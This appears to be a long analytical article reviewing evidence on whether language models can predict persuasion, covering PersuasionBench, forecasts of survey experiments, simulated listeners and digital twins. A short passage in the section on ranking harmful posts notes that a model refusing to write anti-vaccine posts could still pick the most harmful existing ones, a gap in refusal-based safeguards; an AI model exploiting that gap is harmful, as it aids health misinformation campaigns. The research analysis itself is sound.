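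For instance, the account for AMD's professional graphics cards advertised the Radeon Pro Duo in May 2017 and got 9 likes. Six weeks later, it advertised the Radeon Vega Frontier Edition and got 304 likes. Predicting this result requires information about which card people were excited about, but a model rewriting the weaker tweet can't change which card it advertises.

The order of the tweets may be another clue. Singh and colleagues published seven example pairs with dates from their data, and the later tweet got more likes in all seven. If order made no difference, this would happen about once in 128 times. Seven examples chosen by the researchers can't show whether the pattern holds across the dataset. But if it does, a trained model could score well by choosing the later tweet, because the prompts for the prediction task include both dates.

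Neither timing check tested whether the later tweet usually gets more likes. One looked at the hour and day of the week, and the other at whether a longer interval between tweets goes with a larger difference in likes. If the later tweet does usually get more likes, the 82% ceiling partly reflects that pattern in the dataset, and GPT-4o's score is closer than it appears to the best score possible from wording alone.

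If it doesn't, GPT-4o's low accuracy can't be blamed on noisy likes alone, as it commonly is. GPT-4o gets only 57 to 62% of these pairs right, while a much smaller model with the right training can predict them with high accuracy.

### Likes as a measure of persuasion

A like may mean only that a follower already agreed. Many people who liked Greenpeace New Zealand's tweet about a win for the oceans were presumably supporters before they read it. The number of likes also depends on how many people see a tweet. *Resources for Persuasion Research*, a guide on the website of PersuasionBench researcher Yaman Singla, calls retweets "a noisy proxy for persuasiveness" because content spreads for reasons unrelated to changes in belief, and likes are a noisy proxy for the same reason.

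Both tasks use likes, so this weakness doesn't create the gap between them, but it does limit what we can learn about persuasion from the gap. Singh and colleagues defend the word "persuasion" by pointing to results on other tasks, but those results support it less than they might seem to.

The test on marketing blogs can't show whether a model recognises persuasive writing, because the prompt leaves out the text of the post. When the task is to predict how long readers will stay, the prompt even includes the estimated reading time. The stated chance level of 33% may also be too low. Half of the posts fall in the medium band, so unless the researchers balanced the test set, a model that always answered "medium" would be right about 50% of the time. GPT-4 beat that figure on views, with 70%, but only matched it on how long readers stayed, with 50%.

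The tweets are sorted into the same bands. If the test tweets also kept those proportions, all five general models did worse at placing tweets in bands than a rule that always answers "medium".

Anthropic's data are closer to persuasion because they come from people who read real arguments. But most people in that experiment kept their first rating or raised it by one point, so a model that copied the first rating might match or beat GPT-4o's correlation of 0.51.

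How far an argument moves someone is hard for anyone to predict once their first rating is accounted for. *Can we predict persuasiveness better than Anthropic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reanalyzed the data by comparing pairs of people who gave the same first rating and then read the same argument. How far one person moved was only very weakly related to how far the other did. Predictions by GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o were also weak, but came fairly close to that human level of agreement. A low score on these data and a correlation of 0.51 are therefore both poor evidence of whether a model can predict persuasion.

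Singh and colleagues' other main reply is the rank correlation of 0.69 between their tournament and the other tasks. But a newer, larger model tends to do better than an older one at almost everything, so the rankings could agree even if the tasks measured quite different abilities. The researchers also note that GPT-4o's 71% win rate over GPT-3.5 is similar to the 78.1% OpenAI reported for it on a test based on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. This comparison covers only one model, so it provides little evidence about whether likes measure persuasion.

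### Scores below chance

Unusable answers might explain why GPT-3.5 and Vicuna scored below 50% when they chose between tweets without examples. If a model guesses, but 13% of its answers are something other than A or B and count as wrong, it scores 43.5%, which is about what Vicuna got. A rate of 9% would be enough to explain GPT-3.5's score. Singh and colleagues don't report how many answers were unusable, but both models scored higher with examples, which would fit this explanation because examples show a model what an answer should look like.

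A habit of choosing the first or second option can hide a model's ability by pulling its score towards 50%, but it can't push the score below 50%. If GPT-4o chose by position in half of the pairs and got 64% of the rest right, its overall score would be 57%. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two ChangeMyView arguments was more persuasive and found a strong tendency to choose the second, regardless of its content.

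The researchers then had five models, including OpenAI's o3, rate each argument separately, so that position couldn't affect the result. The models still identified the argument that had changed someone's mind only 54 to 57% of the time. So position may lower some prediction scores on PersuasionBench, but removing its effect wouldn't necessarily raise them by much. Accuracy did improve when Labruna and colleagues had the models analyse each argument's persuasion strategies before rating it, whereas PersuasionBench allows only a one-letter answer.

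### From accuracy to correlation

Many persuasion studies report correlations instead of pairwise accuracy. Under certain assumptions, there is a simple conversion:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between forecasts and real outcomes. Solving the formula for ρ gives ρ = sin(π × (accuracy − 1/2)), so an accuracy of 60% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3.

The formula comes from geometry. For two messages chosen at random, the predictor is wrong when the difference between their forecasts and the difference between their outcomes have opposite signs. If forecasts and outcomes have a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, these differences behave like two directions on a page, separated by an angle whose cosine is ρ, and the probability of an error is that angle divided by 180 degrees. The angle is 90 degrees when the correlation is 0, so the predictor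 is wrong half the time, and it shrinks to 0 as the correlation rises to 1, where the predictor is never wrong.

The conversion assumes bell curves, no ties and pairs drawn at random. PersuasionBench's pairs are not random, because the tweets in each pair are at least 40 percentiles apart. This makes them easier to rank, so the same accuracy reflects a lower correlation. If the other assumptions hold, the outcomes in these pairs differ by about 2.0 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.1 in random pairs. The conversion then changes as follows.

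| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation, if pairs are random | Correlation, if pairs are at least 40 percentiles apart |
|---|---|---|
| 57.1% (GPT-4o without examples) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 62.1% (GPT-4o with ten examples) | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 82.3% (Oracle) | 0.85 | 0.57 |

The right-hand column fits PersuasionBench better. On that scale, GPT-4o again covers 22% of the distance to the Oracle without examples and 37% with them. Its correlation with real likes is only about 0.13 to 0.21. This is the range to compare with correlations from experiments that measure changes in attitudes or behaviour.

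## How well can models predict the results of persuasion experiments?

Models predict fairly well which of many different treatments will have large effects and which will have small ones. In the best-known test, GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, far above the 0.13 to 0.21 estimated for GPT-4o on PersuasionBench's tweets. But the GPT-4 test pooled experiments on many subjects. Choosing between two messages with the same aim is harder, and both models and people do worse at it.

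### Simulating a sample of Americans

Ashwini Ashokkumar, a psychology researcher at Harvard, and colleagues published this test in *Nature* in July 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments with nationally representative American samples. The experiments measured 469 effects on 119,330 participants in total. The original researchers had preregistered all of them, recording their plans before seeing any results. This makes it less likely that many of the findings are due to chance.

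To forecast an effect, Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of an imaginary American, the text that one group in the experiment had read, and the survey question that followed. GPT-4 estimated how this person would answer. The researchers repeated this for a sample of imaginary people in each group, averaged each group's answers, and subtracted one average from another, as in an experiment with real participants. GPT-4 never had to judge which text was more persuasive, whereas PersuasionBench asks models which of two tweets did better.

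The 0.85 figure comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. It used a slightly different version of the archive, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. A correlation of 0.85 means a straight line through the forecasts accounts for about 72% of the variation in the real effects. The *Nature* paper also found a strong correlation, and GPT-4's accuracy was similar to that of pooled human forecasts. Well-known open-weight models, which anyone can download, also did well. This is useful to other researchers because, as Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology points out, a company can change or retire a model such as GPT-4 without notice, after which nobody can repeat the work.

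GPT-4's training data might have included the results of some of these experiments. To check whether memorization explained the correlation, Hewitt and colleagues separately analyzed studies that had not been published or posted online by the time the training data ended. The correlation for these studies was 0.90. There were fewer of them, so the slightly higher figure probably means little, but memorization can't explain a correlation that is just as strong for results that could not have been in the training data.

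### Forecasts about twice the real size

GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of the effects. Its forecasts were about twice as large as the real effects, according to Bickley. A correlation doesn't show this error because it doesn't depend on scale.

The exaggeration doesn't matter to a charity that only wants to pick the better of two appeals, as long as it is about the same for both, but it matters a lot to someone planning an experiment. The number of participants needed to detect an effect of size τ is proportional to 1/τ², so a researcher who expects an effect of 6 points when the real one is 3 will recruit only a quarter of the people required. An experiment planned to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the effect would then have only about a 29% chance.

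The forecasts exaggerate by a factor of two on average, so halving them won't be the right correction for every topic. A researcher working on a new topic would need some real results to find the right one.

### Why similar messages are harder to rank

An archive of 70 experiments contains easy comparisons because people have firm views on some of the subjects and hardly any on others. A forecaster who knows which subjects are which can achieve a high correlation without being able to tell which messages on the same subject are more persuasive.

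For example, suppose three messages about a little-known regulation raise support by 11, 12 and 13 points, and three messages about abortion raise it by 1, 2 and 3. A forecaster predicts 12 points for every message about the regulation and 2 for every message about abortion. These forecasts have a correlation of 0.99 with the real effects, but they wouldn't help a campaign on either issue choose which message to use.

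GPT-4 may well have done better than this forecaster within each experiment, but the pooled correlation can't show by how much. A rough calculation shows how much a narrower comparison could matter. With a correlation of 0.85, the forecasts explain 0.72 of the variation in effects and leave 0.28 unexplained. Suppose that the predictable differences between rival messages are only k times as large as those in the whole archive, while the unexplained part stays the same. The correlation becomes

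ρ = √(0.72k² / (0.72k² + 0.28))

The last column of the table converts ρ into pairwise accuracy with the earlier formula for pairs drawn at random.

| Predictable differences, compared with the archive | Correlation | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.85 | 82% |
| Half as large | 0.63 | 72% |
| A third as large | 0.47 | 66% |
| A quarter as large | 0.37 | 62% |

So the same model could score 0.85 on a varied archive and get only about three pairs in five right when the messages are similar. The excellent results in *Nature*, which use survey answers, and the poor ones on PersuasionBench, which use likes, would be compatible even if both used the same measure.

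Megastudies come closer to testing the harder task. A megastudy is one large experiment that compares many treatments on the same outcome, so a forecaster can't do better by knowing that people are harder to persuade on some topics than on others. Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 15 megastudies, with 606 effects. The correlations between the models' predictions and the measured effects were lower than in the main archive but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters.

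Some of this drop may be due to noise in the human data. Suppose the true effects of the treatments in a megastudy have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the experiment measures each with a standard error of 1 point. Half of the variance in the measured effects is then random, and even a forecaster who knew every true effect would reach a correlation of only about 0.71 with the measured effects. Experts face the same limit, so comparing models with experts is more informative than looking at the models' correlation alone.

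### Ranking harmful posts

Many of these treatments are not messages in the ordinary sense, and we learn little about persuasion from a result about, say, the layout of a survey question. One test in the *Nature* paper is directly about persuasive messages. According to Bickley, the researchers tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. They concluded that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccine posts could still help someone choose the most harmful ones from an existing collection.

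This is simulative persuasion used for a harmful purpose, and safeguards that only block requests to write such posts would miss it. It also differs from ranking versions of one appeal, because a collection of posts about vaccines can range from frightening stories about deaths to mild complaints about appointments. A model may be able to identify the most damaging posts without being able to tell which wording of a story would do more damage.

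### Realistic answers and accurate effects

In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) found almost no relationship between how realistic a model's simulated survey answers are and how accurately the model forecasts treatment effects. Yet companies that offer simulated survey respondents often support their forecasts by showing that the simulated answers look like real ones.

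Treatment effects are usually small compared with the differences between people, so a simulation can be realistic and still get the effect wrong. For example, an argument might raise average support from 50 to 53. If a model predicts 54 without the argument and 49 with it, both averages are off by only 4 points, but the forecast effect is −5 instead of +3. If both predictions had been 4 points too high, the forecast effect would have been correct. The accuracy of the forecast effect therefore depends on whether the model makes the same error in both conditions, and checking realism in each condition separately doesn't test this.

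The data came from a megastudy in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of eleven treatments meant to encourage action on climate change, or no treatment. Some treatments were messages, such as a statement of the scientific consensus, and others were exercises, such as writing a letter to future generations. Participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and could do a tedious task to have up to eight trees planted. All three outcomes were converted to a 0-to-100 scale. Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) each received every participant's profile, plus the text of any treatment that participant had received, and predicted the participant's answers.

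For comparison, Li and Ji fitted two simple regressions to the human answers. The models' predictions of each person's answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, slightly worse than the regressions' 23 to 24. But their predictions of the treatment effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice the regressions' 4.3 to 4.4. The regressions had an advantage because they were fitted to answers from this megastudy, while the basic prompt gave the models none of those answers.

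These errors are also partly noise. The 59,508 participants were divided among 62 countries and twelve conditions, or about 80 people per group. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the measured effect in one country has a standard error of about 4 points, and even a perfect forecast of the true effect would miss the measured one by about 3 points on average. So the regressions may have been about as accurate as possible, while the models' errors were clearly larger than noise alone would produce.

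In one version of the prompt, Li and Ji showed the models the real answers of six similar people from the same country and the same condition. This gave the most realistic answers but made the forecasts of treatment effects worse in eight of nine cases. For tree planting, Claude 3 Haiku's error rose from 8 points to 44. In another version, the models reasoned from a person's values to beliefs and then to behaviour. This reduced the error in eight of nine cases and brought the overall error down to between 5.4 and 5.8 points, much closer to that of the regressions.

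Behaviour was the hardest outcome to forecast. Among the real participants, belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with tree planting. In GPT-4o-mini's answers, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the reasoning prompt. The model appears to have answered as if people who believe more also do more. Across treatments, effects on belief and effects on tree planting were almost uncorrelated in the human data (−0.03) but strongly correlated in GPT-4o-mini's predictions with the reasoning prompt (0.82). This prompt would therefore be a poor way to choose a treatment for its effect on behaviour, even though it gave the smallest errors. In Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, too, effects on attitudes were almost unrelated to effects on signing.

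Li and Ji also rewrote three of the treatments to test whether GPT-4o-mini's forecasts depended on their content. When they reversed the persuasive force of the message about scientific consensus, the forecast effect on belief fell by 4.5 points, as it should. The forecasts for tree planting changed in no sensible pattern. A simple paraphrase shifted the forecast by −0.4 points, removing the persuasive force shifted it by +3.5, and reversing the force shifted it by −1.3.

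The link between realism and accuracy was also inconsistent in two further climate experiments, with 20,785 participants in all. These results are a good reason to distrust realism as a test, but they don't overturn the findings in *Nature*. Ashokkumar and colleagues compared their forecasts directly with real effects and also found that the predicted sizes were wrong. Li and Ji suggest using simulated effects to screen and rank treatments before testing them on people. All three of their models were small, cheap versions, and larger ones might predict behaviour better.

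### Training on past experiments

Another approach is to train a model on people's answers in earlier experiments. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues did this in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. They built a dataset called SocSci210, which contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 openly available experiments. They used it to fine-tune (further train for a particular task) Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, and called the best resulting model Socrates-Qwen-14B.

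On experiments it had not seen in training, the fine-tuned model's predictions matched the distribution of human answers 36% better than the original model's did. Another version of the paper reports a 26% improvement. Both figures are for new studies, so the model learned something general about how people answer.

Its forecasts of treatment effects may not have improved by the same amount. Matching the distribution of answers in each condition shows that a simulation is realistic, but the climate results show that a more realistic simulation can forecast effects less accurately. Fine-tuning on both treated and untreated participants might avoid this problem, because the model can learn what changes between conditions. To find out how much fine-tuning helps with persuasion, researchers would have to compare the model's forecast effects with the real ones, preferably in experiments that test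 several messages for the same cause.

### Forecasts of field experiments

Surveys are the easiest setting to simulate because participants read a text and answer questions, just as the model does. Field experiments take place in ordinary life and often measure behaviour, such as whether people take a job or enrol in health insurance. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested GPT models on 276 papers from leading economics journals.

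The researchers used Claude 3 Opus to extract each experiment's setting and conclusions, and to write two false versions of every conclusion. If the real finding was that housing vouchers reduce employment, the false versions were that they increase it and that they make no difference. They gave a GPT model the setting and had it select one of the three versions. They removed 377 conclusions that were incomprehensible or did not appear in the original papers, which left 1,261, and ran each question 20 times.

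| Model | Correct, answering directly | Correct, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 78% |

Random guessing would give 33%, but this baseline is probably too low. Journals prefer to publish positive findings, so a model could usually rule out the option that a treatment makes no difference, then get close to 50% by guessing the direction. Common sense would help further, since few people expect a payment for attending school to reduce attendance. The models also had to predict only the direction of an effect, not its size.

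Chen and colleagues checked for memorisation by looking at papers published in 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended, and found that accuracy was higher on these than on papers from any other year. This check is weakened by the fact that economists usually circulate their papers for years before a journal publishes them, so GPT-4o could have read earlier versions of many of these. Ashokkumar and colleagues' check is more convincing because they excluded studies that were already online.

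The models got about 71% of conclusions right almost every time and about 18% wrong almost every time. Asking the same model repeatedly and taking the most common answer would therefore not correct many of the mistakes, and a consistent answer can still be wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest that ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas are especially difficult subjects, but the evidence is thin, because subject and tone together explained less than 2% of the variation in GPT-4o's accuracy when it reasoned before answering.

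*Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024), an earlier study, used GPT-4 as the participant in 154 laboratory-style psychology experiments and reproduced 76% of the original main effects. That is close to GPT-4o's 78%. Both results show that models often get the direction of a finding right, but they are weak evidence of whether a model can pick the best of ten fundraising letters that all raise some money.

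### How well people predict

A model's accuracy is easier to judge when compared with people's. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed forecasts from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect predictions before they have their results. The data cover over 53,000 forecasts and 100 projects, 66 of which have results available.

People also overestimated treatment effects on average. GPT-4 may have learned to do this from people's writing about interventions, which tends to be optimistic. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that people's average forecast was still a good guide to the real effect. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, but expertise in the relevant field didn't help. More confident people tended to be less accurate.

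Broockman and colleagues (2024) compared political practitioners' predictions with the results of experiments on real campaign messages and found that the practitioners did barely better than chance at identifying which messages persuaded the public. The marketers in the PersuasionBench paper may have had the same difficulty, since their advertising budgets were barely correlated with results.

Yet groups of experts sometimes forecast very well. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, collected forecasts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The combined forecasts of 119 experts had a correlation of 0.87 with the real effects, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. This was a single experiment and did not involve choosing persuasive messages, but it shows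 that accuracy can differ greatly between models.

Individuals can be poor forecasters even when their average is good, because averaging cancels the mistakes that they don't share. Suppose that each person's forecasts have a correlation r with the real effects, and that any two people's forecasts have a correlation q with each other. If everyone's forecasts vary by the same amount, the average of n people has a correlation of

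r × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)q))

If each person's predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with the results (r) and 0.15 with any other person's predictions (q), the average prediction of 100 people has a correlation of 0.75 with the results. One person would pick the more persuasive of two random messages about 60% of the time, while the group average would pick it about 77% of the time.

Ashokkumar and colleagues report that GPT-4 is about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, which are a strong benchmark. Most organisations rely on a few people's opinions rather than a hundred forecasters. GPT-4 could be more useful than those few people even if it is only modestly good at ranking similar messages.

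According to Bickley, the *Nature* study found that combined forecasts from GPT-4 and people were more accurate than either alone. This fits the formula, since a model and a group of people presumably make somewhat different mistakes. Adding more simulated people from the same model would help much less, because they all share that model's errors.

### What newer models might change

Most of these results come from GPT-4, GPT-4o or small models, which are now old. AI systems have since become much better at forecasting in general. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, and that general models like ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind.

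Predicting a treatment effect requires forecasting the outcome both with and without the message. A system could forecast next month's polls accurately and still fail to predict which advertisement would change them. Alexander lists conditional forecasts, which ask how one event would affect the chances of another, among the abilities that researchers still need to test.

No one seems to have published a test of how well the leading models of late 2026 can rank messages for the same cause by how persuasive they proved in experiments. The newest models may well do better than GPT-4 did, but we don't know by how much. The megastudies that Ashokkumar and colleagues collected would be a good place to start, as long as researchers use only those whose results appeared after a model's training data ended.

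## Can a model stand in for the person being persuaded?

A model is a poor substitute for an individual reader, though it can sometimes predict the average response of many readers. This matters for tests of writing as well as tests of prediction, because most automated tests of persuasive writing involve no human readers. Of the nine tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran, seven use a simulated listener. Three use a model as a judge, two of them alongside a simulated listener. The remaining test uses a scoring model trained on people's judgements, much as PersuasionBench does with its Oracle.

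A writer's score therefore depends on how well another model predicts people's reactions, and an excellent writer can score badly.

### How the tests work

*Persuade Me if You Can*, by Bozdag and colleagues, bases a persuader's score on how far the listener's own rating of a claim moves. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran a version with 100 claims about social and political issues, in which the persuader speaks first and the two models exchange seven messages.

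Other tests measure what the listener does. In MakeMePay, a game from OpenAI, the listener has an imaginary $100 and the persuader plays a con artist who wants it. The score is the average amount the listener hands over.

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests ten models as persuaders in three settings: arguing against an opinion from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, counselling someone in distress, and talking someone into a favour, such as a lift to the airport. DeepSeek-v3.2 plays the listener, using a profile of the person's occupation, personality, politics and way of speaking that the persuader can't see. The listener opens the conversation, and three rounds follow. DeepSeek-v3.2 then judges the conversation, giving marks out of 9 for its quality, how well the persuader adapted to the listener, and how far the listener's position shifted.

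GPT-5.1 had the highest average mark for effect, 5.79. Most marks for quality were above 7, so Han and colleagues conclude that models write well but struggle to persuade realistic people. However, because language models are easily influenced, the researchers had made the listeners stubborn by adding a line to each profile, such as "You often hold your stand firmly". A milder line would presumably have raised all the marks, so 5.79 is weak evidence of how often GPT-5.1 would persuade a real person.

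The listener's instructions can affect the ranking of persuaders too. In another of the nine tests, models try to persuade a listener who is instructed to be either easy or hard to persuade to eat less meat. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that the fifteen models ranked quite differently with the two listeners, with a correlation of −0.30. Each listener had only 40 conversations with each model, so some of the disagreement is probably noise.

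Persuaders' marks for effect on Ψ-Bench rose by 18% on average when they could read the listener's profile. This may exaggerate the value of personal information, because the simulated listener's replies are generated partly from that profile, whereas a real person's replies don't come from a short description. The marks for adapting to the person are also questionable. When Han and colleagues gave two persuaders the profile least similar to the listener's, these marks rose in two of the three settings.

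### Checks against people

In tests by Bozdag and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o were about 30% more effective at persuading than Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers report that human evaluations support their framework and that its results agree with human assessments from earlier studies. But general ability could explain that agreement, as it could for PersuasionBench's rankings. In Dementaviciute and colleagues' version, the ranking of persuaders correlated at 0.90 with a ranking by general ability.

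Han and colleagues tested the judge and the listener separately. They had the judge score real discussions from ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to replies that change their view. A successful discussion scored higher than an unsuccessful one 96% of the time. This measure, the AUC, works like pairwise accuracy.

However, the judge could read the original poster's last reply, which often reveals whether the poster was persuaded. When the researchers removed that reply and had the simulated listener write a new one, the figure fell to 66.9%, or 60.5% if the listener had no profile. So the judge recognises concessions well, but the listener is much worse at predicting when a real person would concede, and every concession on Ψ-Bench itself comes from the listener. The listener also had an advantage in this check because it could see the real poster's earlier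 replies.

In a third check, five people held 50 conversations with one persuader, and simulated listeners with the same people's profiles held matching conversations. The average marks for effect were similar, at 4.94 with people and 4.77 with simulated listeners. The correlation across conversations was 0.45, but with only 50 conversations the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.65. The judge, which is a model, marked both sets, so this check doesn't measure whether the five people changed their minds.

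Models do better when they only have to judge a piece of writing. In one of the nine tests, GPT-4o judged which of two written justifications was more persuasive and agreed with 77% of 211 human verdicts. Those verdicts measure perceived persuasiveness, not a message's effect. Dementaviciute and colleagues note that tests that score arguments generally agree well with people, but results are mixed for tests that measure changes in belief or behaviour.

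### Do the same arguments persuade models and people?

Chen, Chen and Li (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* They took 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one earned a delta. They used only deltas given for a first reply, without further discussion, so that each success reflects a single argument. Eight models then played the person who wrote the post, read each reply separately, and said whether it had changed their view.

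The models matched the real outcome for 54 to 59% of replies. Half of the replies had succeeded, so guessing would give 50%. Chen and colleagues report the results as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it is

κ = (agreement − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5)

GPT-5.5 did best, with 58.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.178, and GPT-4o-mini did worst, with a kappa of 0.079. These results are close to what Labruna and colleagues found with arguments from the same forum.

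Models with similar accuracy made very different mistakes. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite classified about 80% of the replies as persuasive and GLM-4.7 about a third, yet both were right about 55% of the time. The same writer would therefore look more than twice as successful if Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite stood in for the person being persuaded than if GLM-4.7 did.

The models agreed with one another (kappa of 0.19 to 0.55 between pairs) more than any of them agreed with people, which makes it harder to validate a listener by trying a second one. When Dementaviciute and colleagues replaced their usual listener, GPT-4.1-mini, with a Claude model in two tests, the new rankings of persuaders correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. The choice between these two listeners didn't matter much, but both could make the same errors about what persuades people.

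Another person might not have predicted the deltas much better than the models did. Each delta records one poster's reaction, and in the reanalysis of Anthropic's data, two people who read the same argument often reacted differently. Some of the "unsuccessful" replies may also have persuaded the poster later in the discussion. The noise ceiling is therefore probably well below 100%, though Chen and colleagues did not measure it.

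But noise can't explain all of the differences. Chen and colleagues also compared which features of a discussion were associated with success for people and for models. In the table, a number above 1 means the feature was associated with more success, and a number below 1 means less.

| Feature | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Reply includes a link | 1.16 | 1.11 |
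| Reply uses different words from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Reply uses definite words, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Reply has bullet points or similar formatting | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| Reply uses "we" and "our" | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| Longer original post | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Original post uses "I" and "my" | 0.99 | 1.16 |

People and models both favoured long replies with links. Assertive language made replies more persuasive to people but made almost no difference to the models. People were also more often persuaded by replies that brought in something new, while models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. Random noise in the human data would pull the human figures towards 1, which means no effect, but it wouldn't give people and models opposite preferences.

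In Chen and colleagues' study, the estimated preference for formatting is slightly higher for people than for models, although the paper lists formatting among the features that models favour more. The estimate is statistically significant only for models, probably because the analysis pooled eight models' answers and so had eight times as much data for them.

GPT-5.1 also labelled the kinds of appeal in each reply. Replies that appealed only to emotion persuaded 42% of people but 24% of models on average, though there were only about 60 such replies. Models gave more weight to signs of credibility, such as personal experience or expert sources. The roughly 900 replies that combined these with reasoning and emotion persuaded 57% of people and 66% of models. Whether the debate concerned facts, values or policy made no clear difference to how well models and people agreed.

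The replies weren't randomly assigned, so these features may not be what changed anyone's mind. But they suggest how a writer could do well with a simulated listener and less well with people, for instance by repeating the listener's terms and citing credentials.

### Playing the person or watching from outside

A model that plays the poster reports whether it was itself persuaded, which is closer to measuring susceptibility than prediction. Chen and colleagues therefore reran the test as simulative persuasion in the strict sense, prompting the model to act as an outside observer and predict whether the reply had changed the poster's view.

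All eight models accepted fewer replies under the new prompt. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite went from accepting about 80% of replies to about 20%, and it gave the same answer under both prompts only 41% of the time. Yet its accuracy barely changed, from 54% to 53%, because the new prompt replaced wrong acceptances with wrong rejections.

People usually make the opposite mistake and think persuasive messages influence others more than themselves, which psychologists call the third-person effect. Chen and colleagues suggest that models playing the poster give in because they tend to agree with whoever is addressing them, and that this tendency is weaker when they only observe. The observer prompt brought the weights models gave to most features closer to the human pattern. A benchmark can still report very different success rates for the same messages depending on which prompt its designers choose.

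### What digital twins lose

One possible remedy is to give the model more information about the person. A digital twin is a model given detailed data about a real person and asked to answer as that person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins of people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. In 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, 1,784 people and their GPT-4.1 twins answered the same questions.

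| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and party | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| (Random answers) | 62.9% | 0.00 |

Accuracy here is 100% minus the average error as a percentage of the scale's range, so an answer of 6 instead of 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 83%. Having hundreds of answers about a person barely improved accuracy compared with knowing nothing. It did more for the correlation, which measures whether the twins put people in the right order, but that was still low at 0.20. Newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro didn't solve the problem, and the best correlation from any set-up was 0.23.

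A model can rank people correctly without predicting their answers accurately. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. If a model predicts 3 for both, it is off by one point each time. If it predicts 3 and 5, its errors are the same size, but it correctly ranks the second person as feeling less in control. For persuasion, this might be enough to choose whom to approach, though not to predict what they will say.

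The twins' answers also varied less than people's did for 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes, or strong political views. Correlations were lower for political questions and when different participants saw different versions of a question. The second condition also applies to persuasion experiments, where participants read different messages.

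Pollsters have found similar problems with synthetic samples, which replace survey respondents with simulated people. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that in Pew Research Center tests, synthetic surveys estimated American public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The synthetic surveys also exaggerated differences between groups and made some opinions look nearly universal, according to a companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026).

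Simulated people can be too similar to each other even when simulated groups are too different. Suppose two groups have average ratings of 45 and 55 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 25 within each group. A model might give the groups averages of 35 and 65 but a standard deviation of 5 within each, because it treats each member as typical of the group. The gap between the groups would triple, but the overall standard deviation would fall from about 25 to 16.

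The direction of the error also depends on the topic. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten American and Canadian surveys and found that the models exaggerated group differences on some topics and understated them on others. Overall, the models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. Someone using these models to tailor messages to groups might do better not to tailor them by group.

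### When the average is right and individuals are wrong

The error in a simulated average is the average of the individual errors, so the average can be accurate despite large individual errors if they cancel. Suppose half of an audience rates a policy at 20 and the other half at 80, while every simulated person rates it at 50. The simulated average is exactly right even though every individual answer is off by 30 points.

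Real surveys show some of this cancelling. Morris and Leff (2026) report in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* that their synthetic samples came within four points of the overall result on frequently asked political questions. For subgroups, the error averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. They wrote the report for Verasight, a polling firm that surveys real people and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but their results are consistent with those of Pew and Ratto.

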